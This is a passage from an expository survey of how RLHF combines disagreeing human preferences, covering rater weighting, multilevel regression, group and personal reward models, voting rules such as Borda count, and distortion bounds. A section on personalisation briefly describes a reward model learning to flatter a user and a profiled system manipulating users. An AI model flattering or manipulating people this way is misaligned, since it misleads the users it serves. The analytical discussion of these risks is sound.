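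The choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method. Adding political traits to basic demographics reduced the average error by another 1.4 points, while no complex method beat the simplest one by more than 0.3. The extra variables helped cut the error from 22.3 points to 10.6 on questions about political engagement, but slightly increased it on questions about personal finance. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people made the results look more certain but almost no more accurate.

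A developer concerned about emotional tone should therefore weight raters by something closely related to it, such as how much excitement they want to feel. No census records this, so the developer could ask about it in a small survey of randomly selected people from each population, ask the raters the same question, and weight the raters so that their answers match the survey's distribution.

### Raking

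*Raking* is the simplest of the methods that Mercer and colleagues tested. It adjusts the weights so that the sample matches the population on one variable, then on the next, and repeats until the sample matches on all of them. It needs only the population totals for each variable, so a developer can take the totals for age from a census and those for religion from a survey.

A hypothetical target population is half A and half B, and each group is half under 40 and half over. A developer has 100 raters.

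| Group and age | Raters | Weighted count after raking | Correct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, under 40 | 40 | 12.5 | 25 |
| A, over 40 | 40 | 37.5 | 25 |
| B, under 40 | 18 | 37.5 | 25 |
| B, over 40 | 2 | 12.5 | 25 |

Matching the groups first gives A and B 50 each, but leaves 70 people under 40. Matching age then upsets the balance between A and B, so the process repeats until it settles on the values in the third column. The group and age totals are now correct, but older people in B get only half the weight they should. If they have distinctive tastes, the estimate will be wrong.

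The developer could instead weight each combination of traits directly, but with many traits, some combinations will contain one rater or none. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (2021) offers a compromise. In a test on 2016 election polls, it matched combinations of two traits better than raking did, but had a somewhat smaller effective sample size.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

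*Multilevel regression with post-stratification* (MRP) uses data from other groups to help estimate the choices of small ones. The multilevel regression estimates how characteristics such as age and country relate to people's choices. It then predicts the share of people with each combination of characteristics who would choose the excited reply. Post-stratification averages these predictions, weighting each by that combination's share of the population.

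The model trusts a group's own data less when the group has few raters. In the simplest version, it estimates a group's share as

$$\omega \times \text{group's own share} + (1-\omega) \times \text{average of all groups}, \qquad \omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

*PEBS* (2026) describes this $\omega$ as standard. $V$ is the squared standard error of the group's own share, and $\tau$ is how much the true shares typically differ between groups. If the average share is 50%, $\tau$ is 15 percentage points and 20% of a group's raters choose the excited reply, the group's estimated share is 22% with 100 raters, 28% with 20 and 38% with 5.

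This stops one or two raters from swinging the result. But if a small population's tastes are unusual, the model will make them look more ordinary. Good predictors reduce this problem because they let the model pull a group's estimate towards those of similar groups instead of towards the overall average. *Multilevel regression with poststratification for the national level Viber/Street poll* (2020) cites research showing that MRP's success depends mainly on how well regional characteristics predict opinion, and on how much opinion varies between regions compared with within them. Even when MRP did poorly, it beat averaging the answers from each region. Developers have few good predictors of how a country will react to an excited chatbot, so they should expect less from MRP than election pollsters do.

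MRP's record in elections is mixed. In Britain's 2024 general election, the polling company YouGov (2024) used it and correctly predicted the winner in 92% of constituencies. *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem* (Hanretty, 2024) describes a less successful model from the polling company Survation. That model overestimated Labour's majority and gave the party almost no chance of winning fewer than 418 seats, but Labour did win fewer. *Election prediction models* notes that both MRP models and ordinary polls overstated Labour's share of the vote. MRP estimates each group's views partly from data on other groups, so it cannot correct an error that affects all of them.

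Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, applied a form of MRP to chatbots. They asked 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare pairs drawn from 28 models. Each model received an overall score $\theta$, plus an adjustment $u_g$ for every age, ethnic and political group. Its score for the whole population was

$$\theta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\sum_g P_g\,u_g$$

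with the shares $P_g$ taken from census data. Age mattered most. A model's rank among one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55.

The method adds its adjustments together, so it would miss a preference found only in, say, older Asian women. All the participants came from Prolific, where the three researchers work. People who would never join such a site may differ from people of the same age and ethnicity who do.

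### Training on weighted preferences

Sana and colleagues tested whether weighting raters changes a trained model's behaviour. They used comparisons from 1,394 raters in the PRISM dataset and took American adults as the target population. Their method borrows from *sortition*, the selection of citizens' assemblies by lottery. They used software to design a lottery over panels of 145 raters, each roughly matching the American population on seven traits, including age, religion and education. Each rater's weight was their chance of being on the panel drawn.

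The researchers tuned one Llama model on all the comparisons without weights, one on all the comparisons with weights, and one on the choices of a single panel drawn from the lottery. GPT-5.2 then judged which model's answers better followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. The weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The panel model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time, although it was tuned on only a tenth of the comparisons.

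Sana and colleagues conclude that using a representative panel works better than correcting the sample afterwards. That conclusion is weak, because they also prove that weighted training has the same objective as panel training averaged over all possible panels. The large gap in performance must therefore come from something other than representativeness. They drew only one panel, which may have produced unusually good results by chance. The panel model was also trained on each comparison about 20 times, compared with twice for the others, although it still performed better when they shortened its training.

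The panel also shows the risk of weighting on the wrong variables. It closely matched the American population on the chosen traits, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. The software treated a British rater and an American of the same age, religion and education as interchangeable.

### Feedback from people who choose to give it

Selection within groups is especially severe for thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because the decision to click depends on how the user feels. If a share $q$ of users are satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users click at rates $r_+$ and $r_-$, the share of clicks that are positive is

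$$\frac{q\,r_+}{q\,r_+ + (1-q)\,r_-}$$

If 80% of a chatbot's users are satisfied, but only 1% of the satisfied users click to rate it, compared with 10% of the dissatisfied users, about 29% of the clicks will be positive. A chatbot that satisfies 29% of its users would get the same result if everyone clicked at the same rate, so clicks alone aren't enough to tell the two chatbots apart.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this problem using GPT-4's scores as the true quality of the answers. The raw share of positive clicks was off by 25 to 43 points. A multilevel model that grouped conversations by topic was off by 4 to 13 points, but only when the researchers gave it rough information about how response rates differ. Without that information, similar models were off by 22 to 33 points.

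Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that companies can get this information from their own feedback logs. That seems optimistic, because logs do not show how many of the users who gave no feedback were satisfied. A developer would do better to survey a random sample of users in each population, since people in one country may click mainly to complain and those in another mainly to say thank you.

### When the target shares are unknown

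Developers who do not know who will use their system can use *distributionally robust* training, which minimises the worst-case loss among populations that differ from the sample by up to a set amount. A related idea is to train for the worst-off known group. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, report that two distributionally robust methods substantially improved alignment when preferences shifted. *TPO* (2026) also allows for shifts within each group, both in what people ask and in which answers they prefer.

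These methods make a model more cautious, but they don't show which way the sample is wrong. In a simple version of the example, 65% of the raters prefer the excited reply, and the developer allows for an error of 10 points either way. The safest score then corresponds to a share of 55%, so the excited reply still wins. If the developer allows for 20 points, the range includes an even split, and the safest option is to score the replies equally. Making the calm reply win requires information about the people missing from the sample, because no allowance for error is enough.

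### One score for groups that disagree

Reweighting a sample, even with perfect weights, only corrects the average. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) writes the population's overall preference as the sum of each group's preference multiplied by its share of the population. A reward model that gives each reply a single score fits that sum, and *PEBS* points out that the average rater it describes may not match any actual person.

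With the correct weights, the reward model in the example scores the calm reply higher. A system that always gives that reply satisfies 80% of group B but only 30% of group A, or 55% of the population. No other weights can do better, because they could only make the model score the excited reply higher, and 45% prefer that reply. A system that gave the excited reply to group A and the calm one to group B would satisfy 75% of the population, but it would have to score replies separately for each group.

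## Modelling groups and individuals separately

Giving each group its own reply depends on knowing which group each user belongs to. The table shows how many users get the reply they prefer under this design and some alternatives.

| How the system chooses | Users who get the reply they prefer |
|---|---|
| Excited reply for everyone | 45% |
| Calm reply for everyone | 55% |
| One reply per group | 75% |
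| One reply per group, 20% of users assigned to the wrong group | 65% |
| One reply per group, 40% of users assigned to the wrong group | 55% |
| The right reply for each person | 100% |

If the system assigns a share $e$ of each group to the wrong group, the share of people satisfied is $75\% \times (1-e) + 25\% \times e$. At an error rate of 40%, the system does no better than one that gives everybody the calm reply. A system that guesses people's groups from their language or location could make many errors, because people move abroad and often write to chatbots in a second language.

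Most of the disagreement in the example is within the groups. For two groups of equal size, the share of the variance in preference that lies between them is

$$\frac{(p_A - p_B)^2/4}{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares who prefer the excited reply and $\bar{p}$ is their average. With 70% and 20%, this is 0.0625/0.2475, or about a quarter, even though the groups differ by 50 points.

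Many measured gaps are much smaller. If 55% of group A and 48% of group B preferred the excited reply, giving it to everyone would satisfy 51.5% of users and choosing by group would satisfy 53.5%. Assigning 29% of users to the wrong group would cancel this 2-point gain. Only about 0.5% of the variance lies between the groups. In the study by Ali and colleagues, the gap between men's and women's toxicity ratings, roughly 45% against 50%, corresponds to about half that share of the variance.

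### Separate models and shared ones

The simplest design trains a separate reward model on each group's feedback. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, except that each group $g$ has its own scores $s_g(x)$ and so its own choice probabilities $P_g(x \succ y)$. The excited score minus the calm score is +0.85 for group A and −1.39 for group B. The developer can use each model to tune its own version of the system.

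*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) objects that this design treats the groups as having nothing in common, although some answers please or displease everyone. B's model has to learn from B's raters alone that answers should be both correct and calm. If only five raters come from B and one picks the excited reply, the 95% interval for B's score difference runs from about −3.6 to +0.8, so the developer can't tell which reply B prefers.

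A shared model with group adjustments uses everyone's feedback to learn what the groups have in common:

$$s_g(x) = s(x) + u_g\,t(x)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the shared score, $t(x)$ is how lively the reply is, and $u_g$ is how much more or less than average group $g$ likes liveliness. If the excited reply is livelier by 1, a shared difference of −0.27 and adjustments of +1.12 for A and −1.12 for B reproduce the two groups' choices. *SharedRep-RLHF* extends this to many features. The model uses all the data to learn which features matter, and each group has its own weights for them.

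*Partial pooling* pulls the adjustments of small groups towards the average, with the same benefits and drawbacks as in multilevel regression. The developer fits the model by minimising

$$\sum_g L_g + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_g u_g^2$$

where $L_g$ is the total Bradley–Terry loss on group $g$'s comparisons and $\tau$ is how much the groups typically differ. A very small $\tau$ forces all the groups to share one set of scores, and a very large one gives almost the same result as separate models. A group with few comparisons adds little to the first sum, so the penalty holds its adjustment near zero.

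Developers can also apply partial pooling to individuals. *PEBS* takes the score $r(x)$ from a shared reward model and predicts person $j$'s rating as $\alpha_j\,r(x) + \beta_j$. It pulls each person's $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ towards the average. For 1,394 raters in PRISM, the typical error was 25.5 points out of 100 with the same two numbers for everyone, 23.7 with separate numbers for each person and 23.3 with partial pooling. Partial pooling needed about five ratings from a person to be useful, while separate numbers needed about 20. However, partial pooling made the predictions worse for 28% of the raters.

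This method corrects for differences in how people use the scale, but not for differences in taste. If $\alpha_j$ is positive, as it was for all but one rater, the reply with the higher shared score still ranks higher for that rater. A developer who wants the system to learn that someone prefers calm replies has to let the weight on liveliness vary from person to person.

### Two groups in a cooking game

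Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, fitted separate reward functions to two cultural groups in the United States. They recruited 300 residents, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, to play a version of the video game Overcooked. Each player had 60 seconds to cook and deliver as many onion soups as possible. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other player, secretly a computer program, had to walk much further. Participants could leave an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens, which helped the other player but used up some of their own time.

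Earlier research had described Latinos in the United States as more interdependent than White Americans, so the team expected them to share more. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants (F = 11.81, p < 0.001).

The team then used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the rewards that could explain people's behaviour. An algorithm proposes a reward function, trains an agent on it, compares the agent's behaviour with the participants', and adjusts the rewards to reduce the difference. The data were 2,958 stretches of play that began when a participant picked up an onion, 476 of which ended with the participant giving it away. The learned reward for the other player having an onion was 0.08 for the White group and 0.27 for the Latino group, on a scale where having onions in one's own pot was worth 1.

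These reward functions also worked in kitchens that the agents had not seen. The team changed the layout in six ways to vary how much effort helping took, and did not train the agents further. In all six layouts, the agent trained on Latino participants put a higher value on sharing than the other agent.

The last test used a different task, in which an agent repeatedly chose between keeping its money and giving one unit to a poorer agent. The agent with the Latino group's rewards gave more often. This is weaker evidence of generalisation, because the researchers themselves chose to replace "has an onion" with "has money". An agent that earns 0.27 instead of 0.08 when its neighbour has money will tend to give more away. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would have differed in it.

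The groups also overlapped a great deal, with standard deviations of 0.28 for Latino participants and 0.21 for White participants. If sharing followed bell curves with these values, the curves would overlap by about 80%, and a randomly chosen Latino participant would have shared more than a randomly chosen White one about 61% of the time. These figures are rough because nobody can share fewer than zero onions and both standard deviations are larger than the averages. The F statistic, which can be interpreted here without assuming bell curves, is consistent with a large overlap. It implies that about 4% of the variance in sharing was between the groups.

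Some of the difference between the learned rewards may reflect gender. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group. Men shared more than women, and this effect was about twice as large as that of cultural group. Latino participants still shared significantly more after the team controlled for gender, age and politics. However, the team does not report balancing the groups by gender before training the agents.

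Sharing also changed quickly with experience. In the second round, participants played on the harder side, and the program helped half of them. Those who had received help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others' sharing hardly changed. A reward function learned from one minute of play may therefore reflect the players' situation as much as their culture.

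The experiment shows that an agent can learn a group's average behaviour from real people. It measured people's behaviour in a game where sharing cost them no money, not their emotions, so it is only indirect evidence about learning emotional preferences.

### What a demographic label predicts

The *ecological fallacy* is the assumption that an individual resembles the average of their group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership helps to predict individual judgments. They used 111,780 ratings of whether online comments were toxic, from 5,002 people in the United States. Their basic model had a separate final layer for each person. They then added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. For comparison, they shuffled people among the groups at random.

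| Raters | Basic model | With real gender groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |

The table gives F1 scores, where 100 is perfect. The real groups did not significantly improve the scores for any of the four traits. But the basic model already had at least 20 ratings from each person, so the experiment shows only that group labels add little once a model has ratings from the individual. Labels might still help when a model has no ratings from a person.

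Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five data sets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a Llama model to predict each person's rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the person's demographic traits (age, gender, race and education), an identifying number, or both. For people in the training data, the traits improved the predictions somewhat, and the identifying number improved them much more. Adding the traits to the number made no substantial difference. The study also tested predictions for people who were not in the training data, and for them the traits hardly helped.

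The traits had seemed to work for familiar people because some combinations belonged to only one person. If a data set has only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. The traits brought no consistent gain for people who shared their combination with many others.

The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic traits improved predictions and identifying numbers made them worse. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) attributes part of the polarisation in toxicity and hate-speech ratings to ethnic background. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a model trained to place people who rate alike close together, in which White and non-White raters of hate speech partly separated. These findings are compatible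 with poor predictions for individuals, because a real difference between group averages can still account for very little of the variation among people.

Both studies led by Orlikowski used only American raters, so they can't show whether country predicts more than age or race does. *PEBS* partly tests this using PRISM, whose raters came from 75 countries. Of six traits, including region and politics, only gender was detectably related to how people used the rating scale, and it explained 1.8% of the differences in how high their ratings were. But that test measured rating habits, not which replies people prefer. A developer should run the same kind of check on choices between excited and calm replies before building a model for each country.

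### When group models stereotype

Critics object that group models stereotype people. In the example, choosing the reply by group instead of giving everyone the calm one helps the 70% of A who prefer excitement. But the other 30% of A, who make up 15% of the population, lose the reply they wanted solely because of their group. More people get the reply they prefer overall, but a user may reasonably resent a cheerful reply that the system chose because of their nationality.

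RLHF can exaggerate a group stereotype. When the penalty for drifting from the original model is weak, a style that 70% of group A prefers becomes the style that everyone in group A gets.

The objection is strongest when developers describe a group to a language model instead of collecting feedback from its members. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated answers with real survey data. Political views explained about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. Three of the models also exaggerated the influence of country on nearly every question tested. A developer who asks such a model what Japanese users want may get an exaggerated picture of their preferences, whereas a model fitted to the choices of Japanese raters at least starts from their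 true average.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest including questions that the groups answer alike as a check. If the fitted models give different answers to those questions, the difference is an artefact of the modelling. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend reporting the number of people in each subgroup.

### Finding groups from responses

A developer can avoid demographic labels by letting the groups emerge from people's choices. A *mixture model* assumes that there are several types of rater and that each type has its own scores. If type $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the raters, and rater $i$ preferred $x_{ij}$ to $y_{ij}$ in the $j$th comparison, the probability of all of that rater's choices is

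$$\sum_k \pi_k \prod_j P_k(x_{ij} \succ y_{ij})$$

A common way to fit the model is to guess each type's scores, estimate how likely each rater is to belong to each type, refit the scores using those estimates, and repeat. Suppose two types are equally common, and one picks the livelier reply 80% of the time and the other 20%. A rater who picks the livelier reply in four out of five comparisons has a 98% probability of belonging to the first type. After a single choice of the livelier reply, the probability would be only 80%, so the developer needs several choices from each person.

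In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) clustered people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, then trained a reward model for each cluster. The resulting summaries won more comparisons than before. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses a softer division, in which one part of the reward model routes each example to several specialised parts. On simulated control tasks, adding annotators left its performance about the same but lowered the performance of other methods.

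Choices between two options limit how many groups a developer can find. *Sharp analysis of EM for learning mixtures of pairwise differences* (2023) cites a result that two hidden Bradley–Terry groups can almost always be told apart, but it gives an example from a related model in which three groups cannot be told apart, however much data there is.

Wu and Bodhwani warn that a group inferred from the data can predict choices well without matching any real community or lasting value. One group might contain people who like calm replies, and another might contain people who chose the shorter text because they were tired. Before naming a group, the developer should check that it reappears in a different sample of raters and predicts their answers to new questions, and then ask some of its members whether the description fits them.

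### Learning one person's preferences from a few choices

Even a well-chosen group has members who disagree. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* trains a model on data from many people. The model then tries to infer a new person's preferences from a few of their choices and predict the next one, without retraining.

In the simplified version that the paper analyses, $\phi_l$ lists how the two options in an earlier choice $l$ differed, for example in liveliness and length. The list $\phi_q$ does the same for the new pair. The value $z_l$ is +1 if the person picked the second option and −1 if they picked the first. After $N$ choices, the predicted chance that the person will pick the second option of the new pair is

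$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} z_l\,\phi_l^{\top} U \phi_q$$

This works like a vote among the earlier choices, where a choice has more weight if its pair resembled the new pair. The matrix $U$, which the model learned from other people, determines what makes two pairs similar.

The paper proves that this predictor can remain wrong about some new people even given unlimited choices. Its conclusion that choices alone are not enough is too broad, because the proof applies to a simple predictor that uses the same $U$ for everyone. If the relevant features are known and the pairs vary enough, a developer could fit a Bradley–Terry model directly to one person's choices and eventually recover the right weights. But that takes many choices from each person, which the method was meant to avoid.

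The proposed remedy is to record how long people take. In a standard model of decision-making, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences produce faster choices. The model implies that

$$\text{strength of preference} = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average response time}}$$

with choices coded as +1 and −1. The paper tested the idea on 42 people who had chosen between pairs of foods. The table shows how often a small language model, GPT-2, correctly predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data.

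| Earlier choices the model saw | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The model had more information than the table shows, because it also received participants' earlier ratings of every food. A chatbot would have no such ratings for a new user. Response times would also be harder to interpret. People need time to read two long replies, and more time if they are reading in a second language, so the model could treat slow reading as a sign of a weak preference. If that happened more often in some countries than in others, the correction would add a new cultural bias.

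In the exam example, a personal model would have to predict correctly for more than 75% of people to do better than giving each group its own reply. Predictions in the food experiment were less accurate than that, even with response times, although food choices may be harder or easier to predict than a preferred tone.

A developer can model both the group and the individual by using the group's average as a first guess about each member, then updating it with that person's choices. Suppose that 20% of B have a lasting preference for excited replies, and that any single choice matches a person's lasting preference 80% of the time. After someone from B picks one excited reply, the probability that they prefer excitement rises from 20% to 50%. A second such choice raises it to 80%, reversing the initial guess based on the group.

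*ExpertIVS* (2026) found something similar when it simulated individuals' survey answers in 12 countries. When the model had a written account of a person's values, removing the demographic details lowered its accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%. The details helped more when the model lacked direct evidence about the person's values.

### Should every user have their own model?

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for learning each user's preferences instead of a pooled average. Personal models would let people with minority tastes get what they want without making anyone else worse off. This is an advantage over group models, which satisfy a group's majority at the expense of the rest. Gârbacea also cites improvements of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text tasks, but LaMP does not test whether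 people feel better after talking to a chatbot.

One risk of fitting a reward model to one person's choices is flattery, because the model gives high scores to whatever that person picks. If a student always prefers to hear that an essay is excellent, the system will learn to say so regardless of the essay's quality. Pooling feedback reduces this problem by including raters who prefer frank criticism, but does not remove it, because many people enjoy praise.

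Gârbacea acknowledges that a system with a detailed profile of someone's weaknesses could manipulate them, and that satisfying people's current tastes too well could stop those tastes from developing. Gârbacea replies that pooled training also manipulates people, by imposing the majority's norms on everyone. That is a fair criticism of pooled training, but it does not answer the objection, because a system that knows which appeals work on a particular user can harm that user in ways a uniform system cannot.

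Gârbacea's practical proposals are more convincing. Developers would personalise style, tone and level of detail, but keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone. Emotionally charged conversations would need extra safeguards, so a system might adapt freely when it congratulates someone on an exam and more cautiously when it consoles someone after a death. Users could see, correct and delete what the system had learned about them. A setting for tone would go further, because people could state their preference instead of leaving the system to infer it.

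Personal models also need data from every user. Gârbacea points to methods that learn from a few examples, and to software that runs thousands of small personal adjustments on a single processor, so computing power may not be the main obstacle. But a new user has no history, and people who rarely give feedback would keep getting responses suited to the average user. If one population rates responses less often than another, its members would benefit less from personalisation. The profiles also create a privacy risk, because a system can infer someone's politics or health from apparently harmless preferences, even if the developer never asks about them.

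Personalisation works for the exam reply because two users can get different answers without affecting each other. It cannot be used for decisions that must be the same for everyone, such as what the system should refuse to do.

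## Combining groups that disagree

Some decisions about a chatbot's behavior require combining the preferences of several groups. For example, a chatbot greets new users before it knows anything about them, and a ban on explaining how to make poisons protects people who never use the chatbot. An *aggregation rule* is a method for turning different groups' preferences into one decision, and reasonable rules can lead to different replies from the same feedback.

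### Three groups and three replies

Suppose a developer must choose one default reply for new users who mention a death in the family. Reply X is effusive, Y is short and sympathetic, and Z is formal. The target population has three groups, and everyone within a group values the replies the same way.

| Group | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the population | 10 | 8 | 5 |
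| 30% of the population | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 15% of the population | 1 | 6 | 5 |

Four common rules produce three different winners.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who like it best | 55% | 15% | 30% | X |
| Average value | 5.65 | 6.20 | 5.00 | Y |
| Borda count | 55% | 57.5% | 37.5% | Y |
| Value to the group that likes it least | 0 | 3 | 5 | Z |

The *Borda count*, a voting rule, in this form scores each reply by its average share of the vote against each of the others. Reply Y loses to X with 45% of the vote but beats Z with 70%, so its average is 57.5%. X gets 55% against both, so Y has the higher average even though X beats it head to head.

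X gives most people their favourite, Y creates the most total value, and Z leaves no group below 5. When the rules select different replies, the developer should choose a rule before finding out which reply it selects.

Sometimes a single answer can avoid the need to choose between groups. Wu and Bodhwani describe "Overton pluralism", which aims to represent the range of views people hold on an issue. This approach suits a political question better than a condolence, which can't be both effusive and formal.

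Under Borda count, adding Z changes the winner from X to Y, even though Z comes last. Without Z, X would beat Y by 55% to 45%. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, with three or more options, any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must let other options affect the order of two, as here, ignore some unanimous preferences, or make one person a dictator. Gârbacea uses the theorem to argue against pooling preferences at all, but accepts that its formal conditions do not carry over directly to RLHF. Choosing a shared default still requires some rule for combining preferences.

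### Comparing how strongly people feel

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings. Rules that use the strength of people's feelings can avoid its limits, but they need a way to compare one person's feelings with another's. Suppose the 30% group's values were 0, 12 and 20 instead of 0, 3 and 5, either because its members feel four times as strongly or because the developer converted their ratings differently. Z would then have the highest average, 9.5 against 8.9 for Y. The majority's favourite and the Borda winner would stay the same, because nobody's ranking would have changed.

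The rule that helps the worst-off group also now favors Y over Z, because the lowest value in any group is 6 with Y and still 5 with Z. This rule is more sensitive to stretching than the average. Its result changes once the 30% group's scale is stretched by a factor of more than 1.67, compared with 3 for the average.

Raising all of the 30% group's values by 3 points would not change the order of the averages, but the worst-off rule would again pick Y. The average needs only comparable units (metric invariance), whereas the worst-off rule also needs comparable levels (scalar invariance). Questionnaires about feelings often fail tests of scalar invariance, so the worst-off rule, which offers the most to neglected groups, relies on the comparison that is hardest to justify.

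The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can establish that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. If he was right, the anchors that developers use to correct rating scales are conventions rather than measurements. Ignoring the strength of people's preferences is also a convention, since it gives a weak preference the same weight as a strong one.

### The voting rule inside RLHF

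A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's choices has already adopted an aggregation rule, perhaps without noticing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the Bradley–Terry model ranks replies by Borda count. The reason is that the best-fitting scores make each reply's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_{y \ne x} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(x)-s(y))}} = \sum_{y \ne x} P(x \succ y)$$

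The left side rises with $s(x)$, so a reply with more wins must have a higher score. In the example, the fitted scores are about 0.07 for Y, 0 for X and −0.48 for Z. The reward model predicts that 52% of people prefer Y to X, but only 45% do.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any reply any score, and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair. In practice, developers decide which pairs raters see. If they showed X against Y more than 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, X would get the highest score. Near-duplicates can also change the winner. With three almost identical versions of Y among the replies, Y's average share of wins falls to 53.75% and X wins with 55%. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a 2025 result that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can make training robust to near-duplicates.

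Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If a fifth of the 55% group falsely said they preferred Z to Y, Y's average would drop to 52% and their favourite, X, would win. Raters who know how a company uses their answers could do this deliberately.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate how RLHF can disadvantage minorities with a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on university applications. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for university. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, although the information matters enormously to the students who need it. They prove that no method can always rank replies correctly by their average value to users from comparisons between replies, however many comparisons there are. Borda count does give the right order if people's disagreements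 follow the same pattern for every reply, but the Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition.

### When a reward model overrules everyone

A reward model that can give any reply any score will at least match unanimous preferences. But real reward models have to score replies that no rater has seen, so they work from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that score a reply by a weighted sum of these features, and tests them against two principles. *Pareto optimality* requires the model to score one reply above another if everyone prefers it. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the model to match the majority's preference on every pair of replies, if some set of weights can do so. The Bradley–Terry model violates both, as does a broad class of methods that minimise a convex loss.

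Suppose 60% of raters like lively replies, 40% like calm ones, and everyone slightly prefers clearer ones.

| Reply | Liveliness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| K | 3 | 1 |
| L | 1 | 0 |
| M | 0 | 0.01 |
| N | 0 | 0 |

M differs from N only in being clearer, so everyone prefers M. But K and L each beat N by 60% to 40%, even though K is three times as lively as L. A positive weight on liveliness alone would predict a much larger majority for K than for L, so the best fit lowers K's score by giving clarity a negative weight. The fitted weights are about 0.28 for liveliness and −0.34 for clarity, so the model scores M below N. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that the proof similarly adds two candidates that differ by a vanishingly small amount, so their comparison has almost no influence on the weights.

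The theorem applies to a language model when developers fix its internal representation of the text and train only the last layer. The failure may be rarer in a larger network that learns its own features, because such a network has more freedom. Ge and colleagues designed a voting rule that satisfies both principles. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates them less often than Bradley–Terry does on synthetic and real preference data.

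### How much value choices can lose

Respecting majorities does not guarantee a good result on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far a trained system's average value can fall below the best possible average. They call the worst-case ratio between the two *distortion*. They assume that each person's values lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with the same reliability number $\beta$ for everyone.

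If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

If people pick the worst possible reply over the best one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. The system may then deliver only 43% of the best possible average.

The proof relies on a minority with intense feelings. Suppose about 10% of people value one reply at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the remaining 90% value that reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.05. With $\beta$ at 4.6, every comparison splits evenly, so the data don't show that the first reply's average value is more than twice that of any other.

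*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) achieves this limit. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons, rather than scoring replies one at a time. Standard RLHF has weaker guarantees. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, its distortion can exceed 2.34 but not 2.34² (about 5.5). With the penalty, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$, and it is unbounded if developers choose comparison pairs in certain uneven ways.

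These are worst cases, and RLHF can do better than NLHF on a particular problem. If everyone in the three-group example always picks the reply they value more, NLHF without a drift penalty chooses X, because a majority prefers it to each alternative. RLHF chooses Y, which has the higher average value. But if people choose noisily, with $\beta$ at 4.6 and the values divided by 10, members of the 55% group often pick Y because they like it almost as much as X. The share choosing X over Y falls from 55% to 47%, and both methods favour Y.

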